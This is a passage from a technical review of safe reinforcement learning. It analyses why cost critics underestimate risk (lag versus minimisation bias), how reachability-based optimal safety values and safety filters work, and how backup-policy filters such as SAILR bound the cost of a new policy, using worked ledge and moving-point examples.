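Li and colleagues give the most detailed recent record of the gap, which they tracked on five navigation tasks with ten runs per method. They computed it from the critics' outputs and the trajectories recorded during evaluation.

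Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost, and the agents exceeded the limit both while collecting data and in tests. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, more than the way the agent explores, is "the major bottleneck" for tasks with rare costs. Their method, COX-Q, pools five critics that each predict a whole distribution of future cost. The gap in its cost estimates converged to zero. The baselines, including CAL, were either too conservative or unstable.

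A cost critic's estimates may be too low early in training because the critic lags behind the policy. This lag should be worst then, since the policy is changing fastest. But the estimates may also be too low because of fitting error, since a new critic has been trained on few costs and has not yet learned the cost value of any policy.

### What the gaps prove

Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to minimisation bias. Neither group separated this bias from staleness, and their remedies don't show which one caused the gap, because they raise a low estimate whatever made it low. MICE sets $\beta$ from the total error. CAL adds a margin that depends on how much its critics' estimates differ, but critics that are equally out of date can give identical estimates. If four critics all still describe the careful walker, each one's estimate is 0.167, their standard deviation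 is zero, and CAL adds no margin, even though 0.167 is too low for the bold walker.

The gap that remained with two critics is also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues plausibly attribute it to correlation between the two networks. But two critics that track the same changing policy would both lag behind it, which could also explain the gap.

Wu and colleagues also raised the number of updates per environment step from 1 to 10 and 20. The baselines earned more reward but did not satisfy the constraint any better. This result does not rule out a lagging critic, because the ratio counts updates of the whole agent. If the policy also updates 20 times as often, the critic gets no more updates between policy changes than before.

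The direction of the error is more informative, because minimisation bias always lowers the estimate, whereas lag makes it too low only while the true cost is rising.

| True cost of the policy | Effect of lag on the estimate | Effect of minimisation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Too low | Too low |
| Steady | None, once the critic has caught up | Too low |
| Falling | Too high | Too low |

Gao and colleagues report that the critic underestimates cost throughout training. Lag cannot be the main cause when the policy's cost is steady or falling, so the evidence from those periods favors their explanation. Underestimates do the most harm when cost is rising towards the limit, but lag and the error Gao and colleagues describe both produce underestimates then, so the fresh-rollout test cannot distinguish between them.

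### The frozen-policy test

A more direct approach is to stop the policy and see whether the critic catches up.

1. Save the policy and the critic at the same moment, and measure the gap.
2. Keep the policy fixed, collect new episodes with it, and go on training the critic on those episodes alone.
3. Measure the gap again at intervals. The true value no longer moves, so every new episode also improves the estimate of it.

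Suppose the gap on the ledge is −0.06, of which −0.04 is lag and −0.02 is a fitting error that the network cannot remove. A bootstrapping critic with a time constant of 1,600 updates would have a gap of about −0.035 after 1,600 updates and −0.022 after 4,800. A critic that learns from full returns would reach −0.022 in about 60 updates. How quickly the gap shrinks therefore depends on how fast the critic learns, and a tester who stops after 500 updates could mistake the bootstrapping critic's lag for a permanent error.

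The part of the gap that closes is only an upper limit on the error from lag, because other errors can shrink at the same time. Minimisation bias can shrink because a frozen policy is no longer updated towards actions whose costs the critic underestimates, and the fresh data correct the underestimates that earlier updates found. The error of a critic that has had too little training on any policy can shrink too. Any remaining gap comes from the limits of the network or from a bias built into the training target.

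Two additions would narrow this down. The first is a bystander critic, which learns from the same data at the same speed but doesn't influence the policy. It lags like the main critic, but the policy isn't trained to minimise its estimates, so the difference between the two critics' estimates at the policy's chosen actions indicates the minimisation bias. This difference probably understates the bias, because critics trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. The second is the old-policy check described earlier, using saved copies of the policy and many different starting states.

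None of the cost-critic studies above included such a test. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a safety critic that kept learning with one that did not, but they reported failures and reward, not the accuracy of the critics' estimates.

### The nearest precedent

The closest experiment tested a reward critic, not a cost critic. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) ran a fresh-rollout test on DDPG, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. On two simulated walking robots, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. The critic clearly overestimated the return.

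They then trained critics on one of the robots, Hopper, with either a fixed policy or one that kept learning from the critic. They tested each condition at three target network speeds, with $\tau$ set to 1 (no delay), 0.1 and 0.01. With a fixed policy, the estimates converged similarly at all three speeds, though they were more volatile without a delay. With a learning policy, the estimates diverged wildly when the target network was fast.

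The comparison shows that a critic can work well while the policy is fixed but fail when the two learn together. This should hold for cost critics too, since they use the same kind of update. The comparison doesn't identify staleness as the cause, because fixing the policy both keeps the critic's target from moving and stops the policy from learning to exploit the critic's errors.

The direction of the error again helps separate lag from the bias caused by policy updates that exploit the critic's errors. As a policy improves, its true reward value rises, so a lagging critic's estimates would be too low. Fujimoto and colleagues found estimates that were too high, so the bias outweighed any lag. Likewise, if a cost critic's estimates are too low while the policy is getting safer, the bias outweighs any lag.

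The result is a weaker guide to how quickly a cost critic learns. Hopper gives a reward at every step, but many safety tasks produce a cost only rarely. A cost critic could therefore take far longer to converge, even with a fixed policy, and the frozen-policy test would then have to run longer.

### How many episodes a measurement needs

Rare failures take many episodes to measure. To estimate a failure rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the number of episodes is

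$$N \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.005^2} \approx 1{,}500.$$

For a tenth of a percentage point, it is about 38,000.

In their driving experiments, Li and colleagues tested each trained policy for 2,000 episodes. At a simulated T-junction, COX-Q had 21 collisions and the next-best method had 28. The difference is 0.35 percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size, so it could easily be chance. An episode lasts up to 240 steps, so a single test can take up to 480,000 steps, nearly as many as the 512,000 used for all of training. Gao and colleagues' 1,000-episode measurements could take up to a million steps each, a tenth of a training run.

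If training continues during the measurement, the policy changes and the average mixes results from different versions of it. In a simulator, the tester can save a copy of the policy and test the copy. On a physical robot, 1,500 episodes at a failure rate of 1% mean about 15 real failures, and the robot cannot train during the test.

Some applications already keep the policy fixed while they collect data. The advertising platform updated its policy once a week and recorded 51.2 million bids between updates, which would be more than enough data for both tests.

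*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) gives a method for reasoning agents with a cost budget that avoids the problem of a changing policy when choosing what to deploy. The method fixes the candidate checkpoints, the cost tolerance and the confidence level before training. It then deploys the learned checkpoint with the best bound on success among those whose upper bound on cost is within the budget plus the tolerance. This is a sound way to pick a final policy, but it does not measure whether the critic used by a multiplier or a safety filter is current during training.

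### Errors that an average hides

Most of a run may be uneventful, so an average from the starting states can look accurate even when the critic is badly wrong in the few states where a safety filter has to act. Suppose 2% of runs reach a dangerous state after 50 steps, and the critic's estimate there is 0.5 too low. Discounting and rarity reduce the effect of this error at the starting state to $0.02 \times 0.99^{50} \times 0.5 \approx 0.006$. That is smaller than the standard error from 1,000 walks on the ledge.

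*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes failures of this kind. Its agent hands control to a pretrained safety policy when critics estimate that danger is near. On a cart-and-pole task, every mistake happened after the handover, so the agent had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the mistake, a sign that the safety policy had little training in those states. The safety policy did not change during this phase, so the errors were not caused by out-of-date critics. The number of mistakes depended heavily on pretraining, with one safety policy leading to none in three runs and the worst leading to more than 25.

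A tester with a simulator can start the fresh runs directly from dangerous states. Fujimoto and colleagues partly do this by using states from the replay buffer, although a buffer also contains states that the current policy no longer visits.

Another option is to check how well the critic picks out dangerous states. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests its safety critic this way, separately from the robot's performance. In the tenth of states the critic rated riskiest, the rate of later collisions was 6.88 times the overall rate, so that tenth contained about 69% of the states that led to a collision.

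But a ranking test can miss staleness, because an out-of-date critic can still rank actions correctly, as it does on the ledge. For a filter with a fixed threshold, the tester needs to group states by their estimated cost and compare each group's estimate with the cost that follows under the current policy. The groups on either side of the threshold matter most. They may contain few states, so this check needs even more episodes than the average does.

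## Safety values that do not depend on the policy in training

A cost critic needs this much checking because the value it estimates changes whenever the policy changes. The main alternative is to estimate how safe the agent would be if it took the safest available action at every step from now on. That value depends only on the environment, so it stays the same as training changes the policy.

The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that looks for all the states from which some controller can keep a system from failing. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) showed how ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can approximate this set of states. Exact numerical methods can handle only about five continuous state variables, according to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through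 Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021). Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe regions for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

### The worst moment under the best control

Like the safety critic of Rao and colleagues, reachability analysis starts from a safety margin $g(s)$, which is negative in failure states. The value of a state is the lowest margin on the trajectory that follows:

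$$V_g^\pi(s) = \min_{t \ge 0}\, g(s_t) \;\text{ if the agent follows } \pi, \qquad V_g^*(s) = \max_\pi V_g^\pi(s).$$

The first is the safety value of a particular policy. The second is the optimal safety value, which assumes the safest possible policy. (Some papers, including that of Yu and colleagues, use the opposite sign, so that a positive value means a violation and the maximum and minimum swap places.)

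One of the test problems in Yu and colleagues can be solved by hand. A point moves along a line, and its position and speed must both stay between −5 and 5. The agent can change the point's speed by at most 0.5 per unit of time. At speed $v$, the point therefore needs a distance of $v^2$ to stop with full braking, and $2v^2$ if the policy brakes at half strength. The margin is the distance to the nearest limit.

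| Position | Speed | Margin now | Optimal safety value | Safety value with half braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −5 |

The current margin is 3 in both of the last two rows, but in the last row the point is already moving too fast to stop in time, whatever the agent does.

Papers often describe these values as "worst-case", which can be misleading because the values assume the best available control. "Worst" refers to the worst moment on the trajectory, and often to the worst disturbance as well. Suppose a gust of wind can push the point forward with an acceleration of up to 0.1. Against the strongest gust, full braking decelerates the point at only 0.4, so from position 0 and speed 2 it stops exactly at the limit, and the optimal safety value drops from 1 to 0. In the version that Rao and colleagues use, the disturbance can respond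 to the action the agent has just chosen.

The feasible region of a policy is the set of states where $V_g^\pi(s) \ge 0$. The maximum feasible region is the set where $V_g^*(s) \ge 0$, and it contains the feasible region of every policy. The state with position 0 and speed 2 is in the maximum feasible region but not in the feasible region of the policy that brakes at half strength. If training changes that policy so that it brakes fully, its safety value at this state rises from −3 to 1, and a critic that still estimates −3 is out of date. The optimal safety value at this state is 1 both before and after the change.

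### The safety Bellman equation

The worst moment on a trajectory is either now or later, and if it is later, the agent can choose the action that leads to the best prospects. If each action has a certain outcome $s'$, this gives a Bellman equation for the optimal safety value:

$$V_g^*(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_a V_g^*(s')\Big\}.$$

The equation has other solutions. If a critic for the moving point starts with an estimate of −100 in every state, the right-hand side is also −100 in every state, so the critic never improves.

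Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor to fix this:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

If $\gamma$ is again the probability that the episode continues, then with probability $1-\gamma$ it ends at the current step and only the present margin counts. This makes the update a contraction, so the equation has a single solution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial error of 100 falls below 0.005 after 1,000 rounds of updates over all states.

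The discount also changes the value. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 from then on. The undiscounted value is −1 at every point before the crash, but $n$ steps before it, the discounted value is

$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^n.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive for any crash 69 or more steps away, so a perfectly trained critic would rate a doomed state as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9$, seven steps are enough. Hsu and colleagues point out this weakness indirectly, by noting that the earlier safety-only equation lacks a guarantee that theirs has. Their discounted equation, for tasks where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding failure, never overstates the set of states from which the agent can succeed.

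The usual solution is to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the value more accurate but weakens the contraction that keeps learning stable.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the margin at each future moment by a positive factor that shrinks with time. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign, so a doomed state keeps a negative value however far away the crash is. But that value can become very small. In the example above it would be $-\gamma^n$, which is closer to zero than −0.01 once the crash is about 460 steps away. Safe states have a value of exactly zero over an unlimited horizon, so a neural network would struggle to distinguish them from doomed states whose crash is far away.

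### Why data from any policy can train it

For a state-action pair, the critic's training target is similar to that of a cost critic, except for the next action:

$$\text{cost critic:}\quad c + \gamma\,\hat{Q}_C(s',a'), \;\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'); \qquad \text{reachability critic:}\quad (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_g(s',a')\Big\}.$$

A recorded transition supplies everything in these targets except the next action. The cost critic takes that action from the current policy, so its target changes as the policy changes. The reachability critic instead takes the maximum over all actions, so its target does not depend on the policy. An old transition from an unsafe policy is therefore as valid for training it as a new one, and once the critic has learned the optimal safety value, it stays correct when the task policy changes.

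These safety values do not depend on the policy in training because they use the maximum over actions, not because they focus on the worst moment. A critic that adds up costs also has a fixed target if it uses the minimum over next actions. A critic for the worst moment still goes out of date if its target uses the current policy's next action.

A critic that bootstraps one step at a time learns slowly even with a fixed target, so its estimates are inaccurate at first. Chen and colleagues speed up learning with targets that include the margins observed over many steps, 100 on average at their main setting. But those margins result from the recorded policy's actions, so the estimates again depend on the policy that produced the data. If the critic is supposed to learn the optimal value, a long target from a poor policy makes a state look more dangerous than it is, because the record includes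 a crash that a better policy would have avoided.

### Reachability critics that follow the current policy

Several well-known methods have "reachability" in their names but learn the safety value of the policy in training. In Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), by Yu and colleagues, the critic's target uses the current policy's action at the next state instead of the safest action. They chose this deliberately because they wanted one policy that earns reward and stays safe, and a policy that always takes the safest action would not pursue reward. To constrain the policy they wanted, the algorithm needs that policy's own safety value.

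The RCRL critic can therefore lag behind the policy just as a cost critic can. The paper's convergence theorem relies on the same separation of step sizes as the theorems for cost critics. With that separation and finitely many states and actions, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy.

The final policy's feasible region equals the maximum one if training starts from every state in the maximum region, because the constraint requires the policy to be safe from every starting state where safety is possible. Until the policy satisfies that constraint, it may be safe from only part of the region. On the moving-point problem, the region RCRL learned closely matched the numerical solution. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides safety after convergence, and that it has more constraint violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible region.

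*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to random environments with a method called RESPO. A state is rarely completely safe there, so they estimate the probability of ever violating the constraint. They want this probability for the safest policy, and use it to decide how much the agent should pursue reward or reduce harm in each state. But the training target contains no maximum over actions. It is 1 in a state that violates the constraint and otherwise $\gamma$ times the estimate at the next sampled state, which the current policy helped to determine.

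RESPO turns this into an estimate for the safest policy by controlling how fast each component learns. Unlike a cost critic, which has to keep up with the policy, the probability estimate has to learn more slowly than the policy and its critics, but faster than the multiplier. On that slower timescale the policy has effectively settled, so the estimate learns little about the unsafe policies that came before.

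Ganai and colleagues tested what happens when the estimate learns at the wrong speed. If it learned too fast, it converged to the current policy's probability of violation. The agent then treated states it had not yet learned to handle as hopeless, and it earned little reward. If the estimate learned too slowly, the multiplier could grow very large in the meantime, which also made the agent too cautious. So the estimate is independent of the current policy in the limit, but in practice this independence depends on the learning rates.

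The RESPO paper also criticizes RCRL's focus on the worst moment. If a policy becomes safer everywhere except at its worst moment, its safety value does not change. RESPO therefore trains its policy on an ordinary sum of costs, so it also has an ordinary cost critic that can go out of date.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of a changing policy in another way, by first training a policy for a humanoid robot and then learning that policy's safety value from its own runs. The value cannot become out of date while the policy stays fixed, but further training would change what the critic has to learn. The safety critic of Rao and colleagues also evaluates the current policy.

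### Approximating the best action

When there are only a few actions, an algorithm can find the highest safety value by checking each one. Most robots have continuous actions, such as motor torques, so the algorithm cannot check them all. *CrossSafe* (2026) notes that researchers then use actor-critic algorithms such as SAC. This adds a second policy, whose only task is to choose the action with the highest safety value. The critic's target uses the value of that policy's action in place of the true maximum.

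The critic therefore estimates the value of a learned "safest" policy, which is still changing. The agent now has two pairs of networks, one for the task and one for safety, and the safety pair can lag just as the task pair can. In the moving-point problem, suppose the safety policy has learned to brake at 0.4 instead of 0.5. A point that starts at position 0 with speed 2 then stops exactly at the limit. A critic that evaluates this policy perfectly gives the starting state a value of 0, although the optimal safety value is 1.

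This lag is less dangerous than the lag of a cost critic during risky training. As the safety policy gets better, its true safety value rises, so an out-of-date estimate is too pessimistic. Minimisation bias makes the estimate too optimistic, so an overestimate of safety in a trained safety pair is more likely to come from this bias or from missing data than from lag.

The safety pair can also converge before the task policy starts to learn. Its objective contains neither the task reward nor the multiplier, so an algorithm can train the pair first and then freeze it. Training the pair and the task policy together is harder, because the task policy then determines which states the pair is trained on.

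*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) shows how the task policy can still influence the critic's target. The critic is trained to estimate the optimal safety value, but it approximates the best action by checking a small set of candidates made up of one action from the task policy and random variations on it.

Suppose actions run from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration, and the task policy accelerates fully. With the spread of 0.3 that worked best in the tests, the lowest of seven variations on that action averages about 0.6, and the lowest of 31 averages about 0.4, so even the safest candidate would typically still accelerate. The critic would underestimate how safe the state is until the task policy itself learned to brake.

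In experiments on a simulated quadrotor, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations but made the final position less accurate. Replacing the variations with independent samples from the task policy made the position much less accurate, because those samples cluster around the actions the policy already prefers.

The method still had lower costs than an off-policy version of RCRL, which learns the current policy's safety value. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to obey a speed limit, the method's average cost over five runs was 0.0, compared with 391.7 for RCRL. Two of the five RCRL runs broke the limit at almost every step. On a swimming task, the costs were 0.5 for the method and 14.5 for RCRL. The two methods also use different kinds of policy, so the critic's target may explain only part of the gap.

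Li, Kim and Herbert also prove that the agent can allow for the critic's errors by using a margin. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, every action with an estimated safety value of at least $\varepsilon$ is safe, so the agent can accept only those actions. Their experiments used a threshold of zero, though, because nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a trained network. They describe learning an accurate critic from replay data that keep changing as "an open challenge".

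### The ledge under an optimal value

An algorithm can go wrong even with exact optimal values if it misuses them. In the ledge example, the optimal cost is 0 for a slow step and 0.02 for a fast one, regardless of the walker's current policy.

Suppose a safety filter allows any action whose optimal cost is below 0.05. A fast step has an optimal cost of 0.02, so the filter allows one every time. A walker who always takes fast steps has an actual cost value of 0.671.

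This cost follows from the performance difference lemma. Each fast step adds 0.02 to the optimal cost, and a walker who always goes fast takes 33.6 expected discounted steps before he falls, which gives $33.6 \times 0.02 = 0.671$. The filter checks each step as if all later steps will be slow, but it doesn't enforce this. In general, if every allowed action adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the optimal cost, the total can exceed the optimum by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Guaranteeing a total of at most 0.20 with a discount factor of 0.99 would require a threshold of 0.002.

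The same problem arises with a safety margin if the critic averages over random outcomes. Suppose the margin is 1 on the ledge and −1 after a fall. A fast step then has an average next value of $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, which is still well above zero. But if an adversary decides whether the walker slips, a fast step always leads to a fall.

| Value the filter uses | Slow step | Fast step | Rule for allowing a step | True cost value for a walker who always tries to go fast |
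|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal cost | 0 | 0.02 | Below 0.05 | 0.671 |
| Optimal margin, slips averaged | 1 | 0.96 | 0 or above | 0.671 |
| Optimal margin, adversary chooses slips | 1 | −0.98 | 0 or above | 0 |

With the adversary, the filter forbids all fast steps, and the walker never falls. But a limit of 0.20 would let him go fast on about 12.5% of his steps.

A filter based on an optimal safety value works well when outcomes are certain or when it guards against every possible outcome. It allows only actions that lead to states from which the agent can still stay safe, and when only one safe action is left, it imposes that action. For example, the moving point can accelerate freely until it has just enough room to stop, and then the filter makes it brake. An optimal safety value of zero or more means that a safe course exists, but the filter must ensure that the agent takes it.

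For the same reason, an optimal value cannot replace a cost critic in a Lagrangian method. The optimal value is 0 whether the walker goes fast on 10% or 15% of his steps.

### Learning behind a perfect filter

Researchers have often assumed that a safety filter limits what an agent can learn. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter does not. They define a perfect filter by two properties:

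- whatever action the agent proposes, the filter outputs one that is certain to keep it in the maximum feasible region;
- if the proposed action already does so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment, so the task policy proposes actions and receives the results but needs no information about the filter. The theorem has three conclusions. The agent stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place. And if the agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward that any completely safe policy can earn.

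An agent behind the filter can do as well as the best safe policy but no better, because the filter makes everything the agent does safe and leaves safe policies unchanged. Convergence depends on the filter staying fixed. A filter built on the current policy's critic would change as the agent learned, and so would the environment the agent faces.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- the maximum feasible region is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it;
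- the environment's transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and rewards are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

The theorem also requires some technical conditions on the sets and functions involved. It does not cover how to obtain the filter, which is the hard part, or how quickly the agent learns with the filter in place.

It also defines safety more strictly than the constrained problem with a cost limit, because it requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. On the ledge, a fast step always carries some chance of a fall, so the perfect filter blocks it and "the best safe policy" is to go slow forever. The theorem guarantees that the walker loses nothing compared with other walkers who never fall, but he gives up all the fast steps that a budget of 0.20 would allow.

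Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used a safety policy and an optimal safety value learned with the method of Fisac and colleagues. The first filter relied on the learned value to decide whether an action was safe. It still had some violations, but fewer than both comparison methods, one of which was the constrained algorithm of Achiam and colleagues. Its estimates were wrong because the networks were imperfect, even though the optimal safety value does not change as the policy trains.

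The second filter simulated the proposed action followed by the safety policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a safe stop within a fixed number of steps. It had no violations in five runs of each task. If the simulation was accurate, a bad safety policy would make this filter stricter than necessary but not unsafe. In both tasks, the filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the comparison methods.

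### Conservatism, missing data and changing conditions

In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Hu asks whether it is enough for an autonomous car to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time if it can do so only by always stopping and waiting. A filter can be this cautious if its designer assumes disturbances that are too strong. With no wind, the moving point can pass the middle of its track at a speed of 2.24 and still stop in time. If the designer assumes gusts of up to 0.1, the filter allows a speed of at most 2.00, and for gusts of up to 0.2, at most 1.73. If those gusts never occur, the lower limits slow the point without making it safer.

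Learned filters can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. In the experiments of Rao and colleagues, a simulated hopping robot earned an average reward of 1,170 with a conventional filter and 3,267 with their joint method. The averages for a walking robot were 973 and 2,870. These results don't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which applies to a perfect filter and a fully trained agent, but they suggest that approximate filters can fall well short of that ideal.

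A more basic problem is that old data are valid for learning an optimal safety value only if they contain the relevant actions. To learn that the moving point can stop, the critic needs examples of hard braking near the limit, and a task policy that never goes there or never brakes will not provide them. Taking the maximum over actions makes these gaps especially risky. If an untried action has a high estimated safety value, the maximum selects it, and the critic then rates every state that leads to that action as safe. Trying the action would correct the estimate but could cause an accident.

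The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two obstacles to learning these values safely on a real system: the number of samples needed and the tendency of networks to forget. Methods that allow for random disturbances also have to learn a disturbance model or a policy for the adversary, which adds another component that can fall out of date. To collect enough examples of danger for their humanoid, Chen and colleagues deliberately pushed the robot towards unsafe states at the start of each episode, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with hardware.

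The optimal safety value stays fixed only as long as the environment does. Oh and colleagues state that one filter can serve any number of task policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the set of failure states stay the same. Suppose a heavy load halves the moving point's braking power. From position 0 and speed 2, it now stops at position 8, so the optimal safety value drops from 1 to −3. The policy that braked at half strength with no load had the same value, but now no policy can do better. A critic trained before the load was added would still allow the agent to enter that state.

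Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, address this problem by starting with a conservative safe region and updating it as the robot learns more about its own dynamics. New hazards also require updates. If part of the ledge becomes wet, as in the earlier example, the optimal cost of a fast step there rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and the filter with a threshold of 0.05 should start to block it. Data from dry rock would not show this increase, whichever policy collected them.

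## When an old critic is still valid

The optimal safety value stays fixed while the policy trains, and so does the cost value of any stored policy. A critic that is out of date for the current policy can therefore still be accurate for an old one. If the agent can always switch back to that old policy, the critic's estimates can be enough to keep the new policy safe.

### The backup-policy argument

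Let $\mu$ be an old policy. The argument has three premises:

1. The critic is accurate for $\mu$.
2. The algorithm keeps $\mu$ as a backup policy, which can take over at any step.
3. A safety filter allows an action only if it is no more dangerous than $\mu$'s own behavior, meaning that its cost advantage $A_C^\mu(s,a)$ is zero or less. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action drawn from $\mu$.

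The filtered agent is then at least as safe as $\mu$, whatever the new policy wants to do.

Wagener and colleagues prove this with the performance difference lemma. Let $\pi'$ be the new policy with the filter. By the lemma, its cost value minus $\mu$'s is the expected discounted sum of $\mu$'s cost advantages over the actions that $\pi'$ takes. Any action that passes the filter contributes zero or less to the sum. Any action drawn from $\mu$ contributes zero on average, because a policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. The sum therefore can't be positive, and $V_C^{\pi'}(s) \le V_C^{\mu}(s)$. The proof doesn't use the new policy's unfiltered cost value, so no critic has to be updated to track it.

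The backup policy can be unsafe in some states as long as its cost value is low where episodes start, because the result compares the two policies from those starting states.

A designer can relax the filter by allowing advantages up to some threshold $\eta$, but this weakens the guarantee by $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, as with a filter on optimal cost. The careful walker on the ledge has a cost value of 0.167, so guaranteeing a limit of 0.20 with $\gamma = 0.99$ would require a threshold of about 0.0003.

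### Level tests and advantage tests on the ledge

Let $\mu$ be the careful walker ($p = 0.1$), and suppose the new policy always proposes going fast. A filter can use the old critic for a level test, which compares the old cost value of an action with a fixed limit, or for an advantage test, which compares that value with the old cost value of the state.

With a limit of 0.20, the level test allows a fast step because the old critic estimates its cost at 0.182. That estimate is based on careful walking afterwards, which neither this filter nor the one based on optimal cost enforces. The walker's true cost value is 0.671, but it would be 0.182 if the filter permanently switched control to $\mu$ after the first fast step.

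The advantage test blocks the fast step, whose advantage is +0.015, and would allow a slow one, at −0.002. If the replacement for a blocked step comes from $\mu$, the walker still goes fast one time in ten, because $\mu$ does, and his cost value equals $\mu$'s. Wagener and colleagues show that the filter can instead replace the blocked step with the action that has the lowest cost under the old critic. On the ledge that is always a slow step, so the walker never falls.

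| Test on the old critic | Fast step | Replacement for a blocked step | True cost value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at most 0.20 | Allowed | None needed | 0.671 |
| Advantage at most 0 | Blocked | Drawn from $\mu$ | 0.167 |
| Advantage at most 0 | Blocked | Lowest old cost | 0 |

A level test with a limit of 0.17 would also block fast steps and allow slow ones, but only on dry rock. On a wet ledge, where a fast step leads to a fall 10% of the time, the old critic estimates 0.498 for a slow step and 0.548 for a fast one. The level test blocks both, so $\mu$ stays in control even if the new policy would always go slowly. The walker's cost value is then 0.503, when it could have been 0. The advantage test lets him go slowly on either surface. Wagener and colleagues likewise object that a level test can keep the agent from trying anything better in states where the backup policy does little for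 safety.

### Training behind the filter

SAILR, the algorithm of Wagener and colleagues, combines an advantage test with ordinary reinforcement learning. In each round of training:

1. The learning algorithm supplies a policy, which runs with the filter switched on.
2. If the filter blocks an action, the backup policy takes over. In the training data, the episode ends there with a penalty.
3. The learning algorithm updates the policy on this data, with no cost limit and no Lagrange multiplier.
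4. The algorithm can also use the new data to improve the critic for $\mu$.

The penalty trains the policy not to propose actions the filter would block, so that the policy can eventually run without the filter. With a penalty of 1, if the learning algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result on the penalized task, removing the filter adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the cost guarantee.

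This only works if the filter allows at least one action in every state. Otherwise, a policy can collect rewards on its way to a state where every action incurs the penalty, and those rewards can outweigh the penalty. The advantage test always allows at least one action when its threshold is zero or more, because the lowest old cost in a state can't exceed $\mu$'s average there.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks. In one, a point robot earned reward for circling at high speed but had to stay in an area smaller than the circle. In the other, a two-legged "half-cheetah" earned reward for running fast but had to keep one of its links within a given height range. They ran each method ten times on the first task and eight times on the second. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, which included the constrained algorithm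 of Achiam and colleagues and a Lagrangian method. Its final policies earned more reward than those of the comparison methods on the point robot task, and performed about as well as those of Achiam and colleagues' algorithm on the half-cheetah task.

However, SAILR started with a working backup policy and either a model of the robot or a network trained on 10 million precomputed examples, none of which the standard constrained methods use. In some versions, the thresholds were also too loose for the theorem to guarantee anything. The version with the learned network used $\eta = 0.08$, which adds 8 to an upper bound on a probability and so pushes the bound above 1.

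One version on the half-cheetah replaced the advantage with a simple rule that blocked an action if the predicted height after one step was outside a slightly narrower range. This version had no violations during training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no allowed action.

### How accurate the old critic has to be

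The proof requires accurate advantages in the states that the filtered agent visits, but $\mu$ may never have visited them. In a state that $\mu$ never visited, the old critic has a fitting error, even though it is not stale with respect to $\mu$.

Small errors matter because an advantage is a small difference between two larger numbers. In the earlier example of minimisation bias, the critic's estimate was correct for a slow step but was 0.162 instead of 0.182 for a fast one. An advantage test with that critic would allow every fast step and even block slow ones, and the walker's cost value would again be 0.671. Training could lead the new policy to such errors, since the policy earns rewards for fast steps and avoids the penalty whenever they pass the filter.

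Wagener and colleagues bound the damage. If the critic's error is at most $\delta$ everywhere, the cost guarantee rises by as much as

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\,\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is $199\delta$ for a discount factor of 0.99. An error of 0.001 could therefore use up a whole budget of 0.20, although this is the worst case.

The problem appeared in one version of the point-robot experiment, where the filter predicted the backup policy's behavior with a model that gave the robot half its true mass. When the cost was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, violations kept accumulating during training, and the learned policy became less safe and earned less reward. A smoother cost that rises as the robot nears the boundary led to far fewer violations, because it made the filter intervene earlier.

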